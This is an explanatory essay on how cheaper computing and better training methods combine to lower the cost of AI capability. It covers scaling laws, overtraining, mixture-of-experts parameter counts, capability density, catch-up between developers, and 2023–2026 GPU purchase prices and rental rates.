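# How falling training costs and rising capability per parameter together drive AI progress

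## Parameters, training compute and cost

The cost of training an artificial intelligence (AI) model depends on how much computation it takes and the price of that computation. Chips do more arithmetic per dollar each year, and researchers keep finding methods and data that improve the performance of a model of a given size. The two gains multiply, so the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls quickly. Developers have put the savings, along with much new money, into bigger training runs. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, shows the cost of training the leading language models growing by a factor of 3.5 each year.

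### Tokens, loss and benchmarks

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next piece of text. Its parameters are the numbers in the function that training adjusts, and its size is the number of parameters. Each piece of text is called a token, and is usually a short word or part of a longer one. A widely used tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) produces about one token for every 4.57 bytes of English, or roughly four or five characters, according to *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni et al., 2026).

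During training, a program compares the model's predicted probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the parameters slightly to give that token a higher probability. The training loss is the average, over many tokens, of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2.0 corresponds to a typical probability of about 13.5% on the correct token, and a loss of 1.8 to about 16.5%. The loss cannot reach zero because text is not fully predictable.

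Users care about what a model can do. Researchers measure this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. MMLU, an older benchmark, has exam-like questions in 57 subjects. Guessing scores 25%, and human experts average about 90%. Loss and benchmark scores tend to improve together, though a tiny change in one can go with a large change in the other.

### The 6 × parameters × tokens rule

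Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, each one an addition or a multiplication) that go into training a model. For most language models a short rule gives a decent estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) explains the rule that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass, which processes the token, takes two operations per parameter, one to multiply the parameter by a number and one to add the product to a running sum. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about four. The rule leaves out some smaller computations, such as relating a token to the earlier text around it, so it can underestimate the total. For Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model that DeepMind trained on 300 billion tokens, the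 rule gives 5.0 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with DeepMind's own figure of 5.76 × 10^23.

Chinchilla, a later DeepMind model, makes a convenient worked example. It has 70 billion parameters, and its training text ran to 1.4 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP

The dollar cost of a training run is its compute divided by the operations one chip performs in an hour, multiplied by the chip's hourly rent. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, do this calculation for the Nvidia H800, which has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. No training run reaches the peak, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. Denain and Wu assume that ordinary training reaches between 15% and 35% of it, a fraction called utilisation, and that a chip rents for $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation,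 one chip performs about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP in an hour. Training Chinchilla again would then take about 660,000 chip-hours, or 1,000 chips for four weeks, and cost about $1.3 million at $2.00 an hour.

The ends of those ranges give $0.7 million and $3.3 million. Even when the parameter and token counts are public, then, the cost estimate can be off by about a factor of two in either direction. The uncertainty is greater for newer models that have a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model generates attempts at tasks and the training program reinforces the successful ones. Generating text uses less of the chips' capacity, and Denain and Wu apply a lower utilisation to that stage.

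### Scaling laws and the best split of a budget

The compute that trained Chinchilla could also have paid for a model four times as large with a quarter of the text, or for one a tenth of the size with ten times the text. To choose between them, developers use scaling laws, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its training text. Researchers fit them to many small training runs and extrapolate. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models to find it:

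L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the loss that no model can get below. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text. The published constants were wrong because the fitting program stopped too early and the paper rounded the results. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted data points recovered from one of the original charts and got E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366. With these values, doubling the parameters removes about 21% of the second term, and doubling the tokens removes about 22% of the third.

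Applying the corrected formula to Gopher and Chinchilla shows that Gopher had too many parameters for the amount of data it was trained on. The table gives the losses predicted by the formula and the MMLU scores measured by Hoffmann and colleagues.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1.1 | 20 |
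| Extra loss from finite size | 0.050 | 0.081 |
| Extra loss from finite text | 0.132 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 2.00 | 1.97 |
| MMLU score | 60.0% | 67.6% |

For Gopher, 1% more text would have lowered the loss almost three times as much as 1% more parameters. Since either change adds 1% to the compute bill, the developers should have moved compute out of size and into text, and kept moving it until the two gains were equal. In Chinchilla they nearly are. (The table also shows how loosely loss and benchmarks connect: a difference of 0.03 in predicted loss goes with more than seven points on MMLU.)

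Minimising L while holding 6 × N × D fixed gives a best N that grows as compute to the power β/(α+β) and a best D that grows as compute to the power α/(α+β). Because α and β are almost equal, both powers are close to one half. A developer with 100 times the compute should therefore train a model about ten times as large on about ten times as much text. The ratio of text to parameters hardly changes as compute grows, and Hoffmann and colleagues put it at about 20 tokens per parameter.

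This reversed earlier advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using a tenfold increase in compute to train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text, and the large models of the next two years followed that advice. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, fewer than two per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the older experiments had lowered the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) on the wrong schedule. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older law and traced the gap to other causes: how the last layer's compute was counted, the length of the warmup phase at the start of training, and optimizer settings that needed retuning at each scale. After correcting for these, their results agreed closely with Chinchilla's.

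*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) finds the square-root pattern both in the Chinchilla data and in a newer set of runs called Farseer. It also finds that when compute is split optimally between parameters and data, the loss above the minimum achievable falls in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute. Halving that remaining loss therefore takes 64 times the compute, which explains why better methods are so valuable to developers.

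The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is less certain, and is best read as a result about 2022-era models and data. Limisiewicz and colleagues trained 988 models whose tokens ranged from one byte to twelve, and found that the best ratio stays roughly constant in bytes per parameter (about 60 in their experiments), so the ratio in tokens changes with the tokenizer. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) disputes the formula itself. The formula adds a term for model size to a term for the amount of training text, which implies that extra text helps a small model exactly as much as a large one, and the paper's measurements contradict this. Raising the sum of the two terms to a power fitted to the data cuts the prediction error on the paper's largest test runs from about 5% to under 1%. At the compute of today's largest models, the two formulas recommend token-to-parameter ratios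 that differ by a factor of 100.

### The cost of use, and overtraining

Running a trained model requires only the forward pass, which takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, or 1.4 × 10^11 FLOP per token for Chinchilla. Training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so the total compute used to run a model equals its training compute once it has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. The dollar cost of running the model reaches the cost of training it sooner, because chips usually run at lower utilisation in use than in training.

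A developer who expects many users has a reason to train a smaller model on more tokens than the compute-optimal split calls for. According to the corrected formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss after about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but using it would take half as much compute per token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have required less compute in total.

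Overtraining means training a model on more tokens than would give the best result for its training compute, so that a smaller model performs better. It has become normal. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that OLMo-7B, a small open model, was trained on 17.5 times the Chinchilla amount of text, and Meta's Llama 3 70B on over 10 times. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the number of training tokens per active parameter grew by a factor of 3.1 a year between 2022 and mid-2025 in models that anyone can download. Part of the rise in what small models can do therefore comes from using more training compute. The exact tradeoff between model size and training compute is uncertain, because heavily overtrained models are among the cases where Videau and colleagues find the older formula least accurate.

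### Total and active parameters

The models discussed so far use every parameter to process every token. Many recent models instead have a mixture-of-experts design. Their layers contain many parallel blocks of parameters, called "experts", and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. The number of active parameters, those used for each token, is therefore much smaller than the total.

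The rules for estimating training compute use the active parameter count. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has about 670 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The rule gives 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to the 3.4 × 10^24 in Epoch AI's table of released models. Using the total count would make the estimate 18 times too high. The choice of count changes the tokens-per-parameter ratio by the same factor. The ratio is 22 with the total count, which looks like Chinchilla, and 400 with the active count, which looks like extreme overtraining. Neither is directly comparable to the Chinchilla ratio of 20 from 2022, which came from models without experts.

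Total parameters still cost money because all of them have to sit in memory. Kimi K3.1 Pro, one of the strongest downloadable models of late 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 104 billion of them active, and takes up 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter, according to *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), a report on a Chinese technology news site. The model needs only about 1.5 times as much arithmetic per token as Chinchilla, but it is far too big for a home computer.

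### One training run and a research budget

The $1.3 million for Chinchilla covers a single successful run. Developers also pay for smaller experiments, synthetic training data and models they never release. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024, which was about $5 billion, and 12.3% and 22.6% at two much smaller Chinese firms, Z.ai and MiniMax. At OpenAI's ratio, a developer with a $1.3 million final run would spend roughly $14 million on research computing in total, excluding salaries.

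The estimates have wide error bars and cover only three companies, but the gap is large enough to change how a cheap training run should be interpreted. A developer may have spent little on its final run because it already knew what would work, perhaps because others had paid to find out.

### Fixed size and fixed capability

One way to measure the cost of training a model like this one is to price a repeat of the same run, with the same number of parameters and the same text. The FLOP count stays the same, so the cost falls only as computing gets cheaper. According to Epoch AI's dashboard, chip performance per dollar has grown 49% a year since 2023. At that pace, a $1.3 million run would cost about $0.9 million a year later and would still produce a model that scores 67.6% on MMLU.

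The cost of reaching a fixed capability, such as a score of 67.6%, falls faster than the cost of repeating a fixed training run. Both fall with the price of computing, but a developer who only needs to reach the score can also change the architecture, the data and the split of compute between model size and training text, and so use fewer FLOPs. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the switch to Chinchilla's split alone cut the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four. To track such gains over time, the paper treats each parameter and each token as if it counted for more every year.

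Parameter counts make it easy to confuse rising capability per parameter with falling training costs. Llama 3 70B can do more than Chinchilla with the same 70 billion parameters, but it took over 13 times as much compute to train (7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, according to Epoch AI's table). Nearly all of the increase came from training on more text.

Distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one, makes the second question even harder to answer. The smaller model can reach a given score with little training compute of its own, but only after somebody has trained the stronger one. Denain and Wu cite Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude for distillation. MiniMax's training costs would not include what Anthropic spent on Claude.

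## How cheaper training and greater capability per parameter combine

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe the path from money to performance as two conversions in a row. Hardware price-performance, written f_h, converts an investment of i dollars into operations. Training efficiency, written f_a, converts operations into performance, meaning something directly measurable such as the loss on a test set. Feeding the output of f_h into f_a gives

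performance = f_a(f_h(i))

The same amount of money buys more performance over time because chips provide more computation per dollar and better methods get more performance from that computation. Pilz and colleagues give the example of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. This cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of at least 200-fold. The price-performance of machine-learning chips was doubling about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four. Better methods, and anything else that changed in those years, must account for the remaining factor of 50.

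The formula alone does not make the two gains multiply. They multiply if a better method works like a constant multiple of compute, so that a model trained the new way with C operations performs like one trained the old way with, say, 3C. The larger number is the model's effective compute. Estimates of the yearly gain in training efficiency vary widely, but a factor of three is a common central figure: *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay, lists three estimates that all lie between about three and four. Together with the 49% yearly gain in chip performance per dollar, a threefold gain means that the effective compute a dollar buys grows by 1.49 × 3, or about 4.5 times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* allows for efficiency gains of ten times a year or more, which would make it 15. (If a method's advantage grows with the compute used, no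 single yearly factor describes small and large developers alike.)

### The access effect and the performance effect

The framework comes from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020), which examines whether methods that need less data would help small companies catch up with companies that own a lot of it. Let f(d) be the performance a method reaches with an amount of data d. A more efficient method performs as though it had a larger amount, g(d), so its performance is f(g(d)). If more data always helps, a developer who keeps using d gets a better model, which is the performance effect. A developer who needs only the old performance can reach it with less data, which is the access effect. Both effects are the same change on a graph of performance against data, because moving a rising curve up also moves it left.

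Who benefits most depends on the form of g. If g adds a fixed amount, g(d) = d + c, it helps a company with little data far more than one with a lot. This form might describe simulated data that everyone can use. If g multiplies by a constant, g(d) = a × d, every company gets the same proportional increase.

Pilz and colleagues use dollars instead of data and follow three developers who each spend a different but constant amount. Capability X appears once performance passes a certain level that none of them can reach at first. As efficiency improves, the largest spender reaches it first, followed by a mid-sized company and eventually an individual with a small budget. By then the capability has spread to all three, but the largest spender is still ahead, performing well past that level, and may have found other capabilities.

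If effective compute per dollar grows by a constant factor of 4.5 each year, it takes about 18 months to grow tenfold. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget therefore reaches a given capability level about 18 months after the leader. With a thousandth of the budget, the delay is 4.6 years. These delays stay constant as long as the budgets do.

This lets us infer the order in which developers reach a capability, but very little about how valuable the lead is. Tucker and colleagues point out that a model that raises user engagement by 5% earns more for a company with more users, so an improvement available to everyone can still favour the largest firm. In a pure winner-take-all market, such an improvement changes nothing because the ranking stays the same. Where a product needs a minimum performance before anyone will buy it, as self-driving cars do, an improvement that lifts only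 one company over the threshold makes the market more concentrated.

### Performance ceilings

The leader's advantage shrinks if performance has a ceiling. Programs that recognise handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, leaving little room for improvement, and a voice-control system with a fixed list of commands gains nothing from knowing rarer words. Pilz and colleagues argue that in such cases the access effect continues while the performance effect fades, and smaller developers catch up. Steeply diminishing returns can shrink the leader's advantage in much the same way, even without a hard limit.

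*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) compares a developer that always spends $1,000 on training with one that starts at $1,000 and multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year. For both, hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and training efficiency by a factor of 2.8. The loss above the minimum is 1070 × C^−0.155, where C is effective compute. This formula implies that the gap in loss between the two developers peaks at about 0.20 after a little over three years. After ten years it has fallen to 0.09, even though the larger developer now spends around $340 million on a run. The gap narrows because the larger developer has already removed most of the loss that can be removed, so the $1,000 developer's loss is now falling faster.

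Their check against real models gave less clear results. Among models in a fixed price range, the best score on MMLU-Pro (a harder successor to MMLU) converged on the best score overall. When they compared models by parameter count instead, the gap between the two scores looked constant or growing, and they called the data inconclusive.

There is also little reason to care about loss for its own sake. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, shows that the conclusion depends on how one measures performance. If the measure has an upper limit, the gap between the two developers eventually shrinks to nothing. If it has no limit and grows reasonably regularly, the gap closes only when the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. A thousandfold increase in compute, from 10^23 to 10^26 operations,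 raises this double logarithm by only 3%. Most unbounded measures that researchers use grow faster, so the leader stays ahead on them.

The same capability can fall on both sides of this line, depending on how it is measured. Suppose a task has many steps, and a model gets each step wrong with probability ε. The longest task it finishes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps, so an error rate of 1% allows 69 steps and an error rate of 0.1% allows 693. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks trivial, but it makes the longest task one can hand over ten times as long, and the next decimal place can do the same again. Tucker and colleagues made nearly the same observation about ceilings six years earlier. However, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times the compute.

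The appropriate measure depends on the use. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so someone who wants to beat humans at chess has no reason to pay for more compute, but someone who wants to beat another chess program does. Pilz and colleagues expect the same in trading and in court, where a small advantage over the opponent can decide the outcome. The claim that large spenders keep a lead therefore seems sound for competitive and open-ended work, but wrong in the long run for tasks with a fixed standard of success. Even on those tasks, the gap can widen for years before it narrows.

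### Unequal budgets and unequal methods

The three-developer example also assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone can use every improvement, and that developers have only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues relax all three assumptions.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If a leader's training budget grows 3.5 times a year while a follower's stays the same, and both get 4.5 times more effective compute per dollar each year, the follower's delay in matching the leader grows by about ten months each year.

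Followers now seem to catch up faster than the arithmetic above predicts. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (Z.ai) combined. By that arithmetic, a tenfold gap should mean a delay of about 18 months. Yet the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by only about four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months. The comparison is rough, because other companies also make strong open-weight models and total compute spending includes much besides training. Still, efficiency alone would have to improve a thousandfold a year to turn a tenfold gap in budgets into a four-month delay. Followers are much more likely to be getting help from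 the leaders, by distilling their models, building on parameters that others have released, or learning from published work which methods are worth trying.

Unequal access to methods should have the opposite effect. OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this about GPT-4 in 2023. Google, Meta and Amazon design their own chips, which probably cost their own teams less than outside customers. If the leaders' f_a and f_h are better than everyone else's, the gap in performance is larger than the difference in budgets alone would produce.

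*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) looked for such advantages in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. It fitted MMLU-Pro scores to training compute, release period and developer, and attributed to each developer the efficiency its models shared. By this estimate, Microsoft's models were about 61 times as compute-efficient as those of small developers, and DeepSeek's were 2.3 times as efficient. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80% to 90% of performance. The large differences in efficiency mostly helped developers make good small models.

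This is some evidence that secret methods are not what keeps the leaders ahead, but it is weaker than it looks. The regression implies that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are roughly 9 to 13 times as efficient as small developers, but the errors are so wide that they might have no advantage. The compute figures for many closed models are also outside estimates. The "secret sauce" includes good training data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so some of it is compute that somebody else paid for. In any case, Fogelson and colleagues show that secrecy only delays convergence on bounded measures, provided some progress keeps reaching everyone.

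### From a budget to a model size

None of these papers states the combined gain as a model size. The derivation that follows is an illustration, not a published estimate.

Let K be the training budget in dollars, p the price of one operation, N the number of parameters and r the number of tokens per parameter. The model trains on r × N tokens, so by the usual rule its training compute is 6 × N × rN, or 6rN². Multiplying by the price gives K = 6prN², and therefore

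N = √(K / 6pr)

Capability density, ρ, is the size a reference model would need to match a given model, divided by that model's actual size. Multiplying N by ρ gives the effective size, which is the size of the matching reference model:

effective size = ρ × √(K / 6pr)

If the number of training tokens per parameter, r, is fixed, a larger model also needs more text, so the number of parameters a given budget can train grows with the square root of the available compute. Halving the price of an operation therefore allows only 41% more parameters. Effective parameter count rises in direct proportion to density, ρ. A reference model ρ times as large, trained at the same r, takes ρ² times the compute, so a threefold gain in training efficiency corresponds to a density of √3, or about 1.73.

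The table starts with the $1.3 million it would cost to retrain Chinchilla and applies a year of progress. The reference models are trained on 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla was.

| | Today | Cheaper compute only | Better methods only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 85 billion | 70 billion | 85 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
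| Capability density | 1 | 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 |
| Effective size | 70 billion | 85 billion | 121 billion | 148 billion |
| Effective compute, relative to today | 1 | 1.49 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Cost of matching Chinchilla | $1.3 million | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $0.3 million |

The same money buys 2.1 times the effective size (1.22 × 1.73), which is equivalent to 4.5 times the effective compute because compute grows as the square of size. The effective size shows the performance effect, and the bottom row shows the access effect. A developer who took the whole gain as savings would train a model with about 40 billion parameters on 0.8 trillion tokens.

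These multiples make the change in the model seem larger than it is. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a year of combined progress lowers the loss by about 0.04, or 23% of the loss above the minimum. That is slightly more than the reduction from Gopher to Chinchilla.

The square root applies only to training. Running a larger model requires no extra text, so compute that is 1.49 times cheaper lets a user run a model 1.49 times as large at the same cost. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024), which introduced capability density, therefore multiplies the growth in density by the whole hardware trend. By this calculation, the largest effective model size that chips of a given price can run doubles every 88 days. That rate is meaningful for someone who downloads a finished model, but it does not measure how fast training gets cheaper.

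### Counting one gain twice

Developers can raise density by spending more on training, so multiplying the growth of density from one paper by the growth of hardware price-performance from another is unreliable.

The overtrained 35-billion-parameter model described earlier matches Chinchilla's loss but takes 30% more compute to train. It performs as well as a reference model twice its size, so its density is 2. At a fixed r, a density of 2 would mean a fourfold gain in training efficiency. But the training method hasn't improved, and inferring a fourfold gain from this model's density would overstate its training efficiency by a factor of about five.

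The error comes from taking the density ρ from overtrained models while leaving r at 20 tokens per parameter. The formula for effective size gives the right answer if r changes as well. Raising r to 104 shrinks the largest model the compute budget can train by a factor of 2.28, which more than cancels the doubling of density. With Chinchilla's original budget, effective size would fall from 70 billion parameters to about 61 billion.

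Even this example may make overtraining look better than it is. The experiments in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) show that the usual way of fitting the formula overestimates how much extra text helps in very long runs, so the smaller model might need more text than the formula predicts.

In released models, r has risen. Epoch AI estimates that tokens per active parameter in open-weight models grow by a factor of 3.1 each year. At that rate, a constant budget would pay for a model about 31% smaller each year, despite cheaper compute, and density would have to rise 1.44 times a year to keep the effective size constant. Ignoring the trend in r would overstate the yearly growth in effective compute for a given budget by a factor of 3.1, which is as large as the whole assumed gain in training efficiency.

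Developers have good reasons to accept the higher training cost. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (Roberts, Cho and colleagues, 2026) examines models that answer a question several times and succeed if any attempt is right. With a fixed amount of compute for answering, a smaller model gets more attempts. Results from 106 small models showed that the best choice under such a budget was to train a much smaller model on far more text than Chinchilla's ratio recommends. None had more than 901 million parameters, so applying this result to large models is an extrapolation. But the result suggests that density and training cost per parameter will keep rising together as long as people use models heavily.

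The definition of density adds to the problem. Xiao and colleagues compare every model with reference models trained on one trillion tokens, regardless of how many tokens the model itself was trained on. Meta's first Llama was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion, and any gain from the extra text counts towards density. Xiao and colleagues attribute the rise in density largely to more and better training data. Better data counts as training efficiency because it gets more out of each operation, but training on more data simply uses more compute.

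Real progress can also leave density unchanged. Suppose a new method makes every token count as three. A developer could keep Chinchilla's size and amount of text, and get a density of about 1.6. The better choice would be to train a model 1.73 times as large on 1.73 times less text. That model would perform exactly like a reference model of its size, so its density would be 1, even though it gets the full benefit of a threefold gain in training efficiency. The gain appears as a lower r. This may not be far-fetched, as Ho and colleagues attribute much more of past progress to better use of data than to better use of parameters.

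Gundlach and colleagues double-count some gains in a second calculation, which covers users who pay a fixed price per token. Based on falling prices, they assume that the effective size of the model such a user can run grows ninefold a year. They square this to get effective compute and then multiply by 2.8 for training efficiency, which gives growth of about 227-fold a year until the user reaches the best model available. They acknowledge that the ninefold figure already includes part of the gain in training efficiency, but they leave the overlap in because Ho and colleagues' estimates suggest that it is small. The ninefold figure also reflects overtraining and distillation, which cost money too.

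When estimating the cost of training, it is safer to multiply hardware price-performance by training efficiency and leave density out. Even then, the two factors may be hard to separate in historical data. Ho and colleagues warn that developers tended to adopt better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed. They also warn that their method cannot distinguish better data from better use of the same data.

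## What training compute costs and how much developers buy

The 49%-a-year figure for hardware price-performance is based on what buyers paid for AI chips between early 2023 and the end of 2025. Many developers rent chips instead, and rents rose steeply in 2026. A company that bought the newest chips could repeat an old training run for much less than before, but one that rented older chips by the year had to pay more.

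### What a dollar buys in chips

Epoch AI bases its series on sales of 24 AI chips from companies including Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. For each quarter, it divides the total computing power of the chips sold by the total spent on them, in constant 2025 dollars, so chips that buyers spent more on count for more. Computing power per dollar grew 49% a year on an exponential trend fitted to the twelve quarters, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives about 40%, so the rate depends on how the trend is calculated.

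Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips replaced its H100 and the closely related H200. The table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, shows the switch. A value of 1 represents the H100's performance per dollar at its 2025 price.

| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending | Average performance per dollar |
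|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Spring 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Late 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Spring 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Late 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

The H100 itself fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025, which raised its performance per dollar by about 25% after inflation. Nearly all the rest of the improvement came from buyers moving to newer chips. The pace looks similar over a longer period. Nvidia's GB300, from 2025, costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 did in 2016 but has roughly 200 times the computing power. That is a 37-fold gain per dollar over nine years, which is also 49% a year.

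The series uses the peak speeds on manufacturers' specification sheets, and its prices cover only the chip and the card or module it sits on, not servers, networks, buildings or electricity. Epoch AI prices Google's and Amazon's chips at roughly what those companies pay their manufacturers, so Google's TPU v6e has almost six times the H100's performance per dollar in the series. Google gets that price when it trains its own models, but an outside customer would not.

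### Lower-precision arithmetic

Chips do arithmetic faster when they store each number in fewer bits, but the numbers are less precise. An H100 can do about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Epoch AI multiplies operations per second by the number of bits per number, so 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits and 2 × 10^15 at 8 bits both count as 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second. The 49% therefore excludes the speedup from switching to fewer bits.

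A developer who learns to train well at 8 bits instead of 16 gets up to twice as many operations per dollar, in addition to the usual growth of 49% a year. If one such doubling takes four years, it adds 19% a year, which compounds with the 49% to give about 77%. These savings will eventually run out, because a number needs at least one bit. Charts that track a single older format miss the gain from lower precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit speeds and notes that modern training typically runs on faster, less precise arithmetic.

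### Rents rose in 2026

The price of a one-year contract for an H100 rose 38% in five months, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). The report, by a chip-industry research firm, draws on monthly surveys of more than 100 cloud companies and customers.

Rents had been falling until then. The price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists one-year contracts at $2.70 to $3.40 in early 2023. The fall from the middle of that range to $1.70 is about 20% a year. Most people in the industry expected old chips to keep getting cheaper as Blackwell chips arrived, since Blackwell computes at a lower cost.

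The best figure for the price of renting an H100 in late 2026 is $2.74 an hour, on October 16. It comes from a volume-weighted index of completed rentals at specialist cloud companies. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports it alongside a median advertised price of $3.53 for the same week, based on what 34 providers were asking for rentals without a long commitment.

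Other measures give different price levels. The trading platform Ornn put the H100 rental price at $3.28 on September 7, up 22% in a month, according to the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026). The indexes differ so much that switching from one to another can create or hide a year's worth of price change.

The rise in rents may already be reversing. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply. Even so, Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, found that rents rose over the year as a whole, while the prices AI companies charge their customers plunged.

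The earlier estimate for retraining Chinchilla was 660,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same peak speed as the H100. Only the rent changes in the following table.

| Date | Price of an H100-hour | Kind of price | Cost of retraining Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | $3.05 | One-year contract (middle of range) | $2.0 million |
| October 2025 | $1.70 | One-year contract | $1.1 million |
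| March 2026 | $2.35 | One-year contract | $1.6 million |
| October 2026 | $2.74 | Completed rentals | $1.8 million |

The last row comes from a different index, so the 61% rise over the year to October 2026 is only approximate. But renting H100s for an identical training run clearly became more expensive, and nearly all of the saving since early 2023 disappeared.

### Why buying and renting diverged

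Buying a chip provides years of computation, while the rent for one depends on current demand. An H100 rented out around the clock at $2.74 an hour brings in $24,000 a year, nearly as much as the card cost to buy in 2025. The owner also has to pay for the server, the building and the electricity, but a rent this high still mostly reflects scarcity.

SemiAnalysis traces the shortage to a surge in demand, especially for AI agents that carry out long tasks and for tools that generate images and video. Supply also tightened. Contract prices for two common kinds of computer memory rose to four or five times their level a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned planned expansions. Epoch AI's series would miss much of this even if it ran to the end of 2026, because it leaves out servers and uses one fixed price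 for most chips.

Switching to a newer chip helped renters little, because in a shortage most of the benefit of a better chip goes to its owner. In September 2026, 정 reports, Nvidia's B200 rented for $6.75 an hour, just over twice the H100's price. Nvidia's specifications give the B200 about 2.3 times the H100's speed at 16 bits, so renters who switched got only about 10% more computation per dollar on paper. Buyers who chose the similar GB200 over the H100 got 76% more computation per dollar, by Epoch AI's figures.

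Large developers can avoid some of the increase by signing long contracts. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, October 2026) compared data-centre deals by the annual price of one megawatt of capacity. It put contracts of three to six months at about $40 million and five-year contracts at $9.7 million to $18.7 million. Building the capacity cost $8.6 million to $11.4 million a year when spread over five years, so the long contracts were priced much closer to cost.

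Leading AI companies dominate the market for four- and five-year contracts, according to SemiAnalysis, while one-year rents mainly reflect demand from smaller customers. So the rise in rents affects a university or a start-up much more directly than it affects OpenAI. But it also matters to a company with cheap long-term capacity, because some renters have begun subletting their chips. A company that could sublet gives up the market rent on every chip it uses for training.

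### Frontier compute and spending

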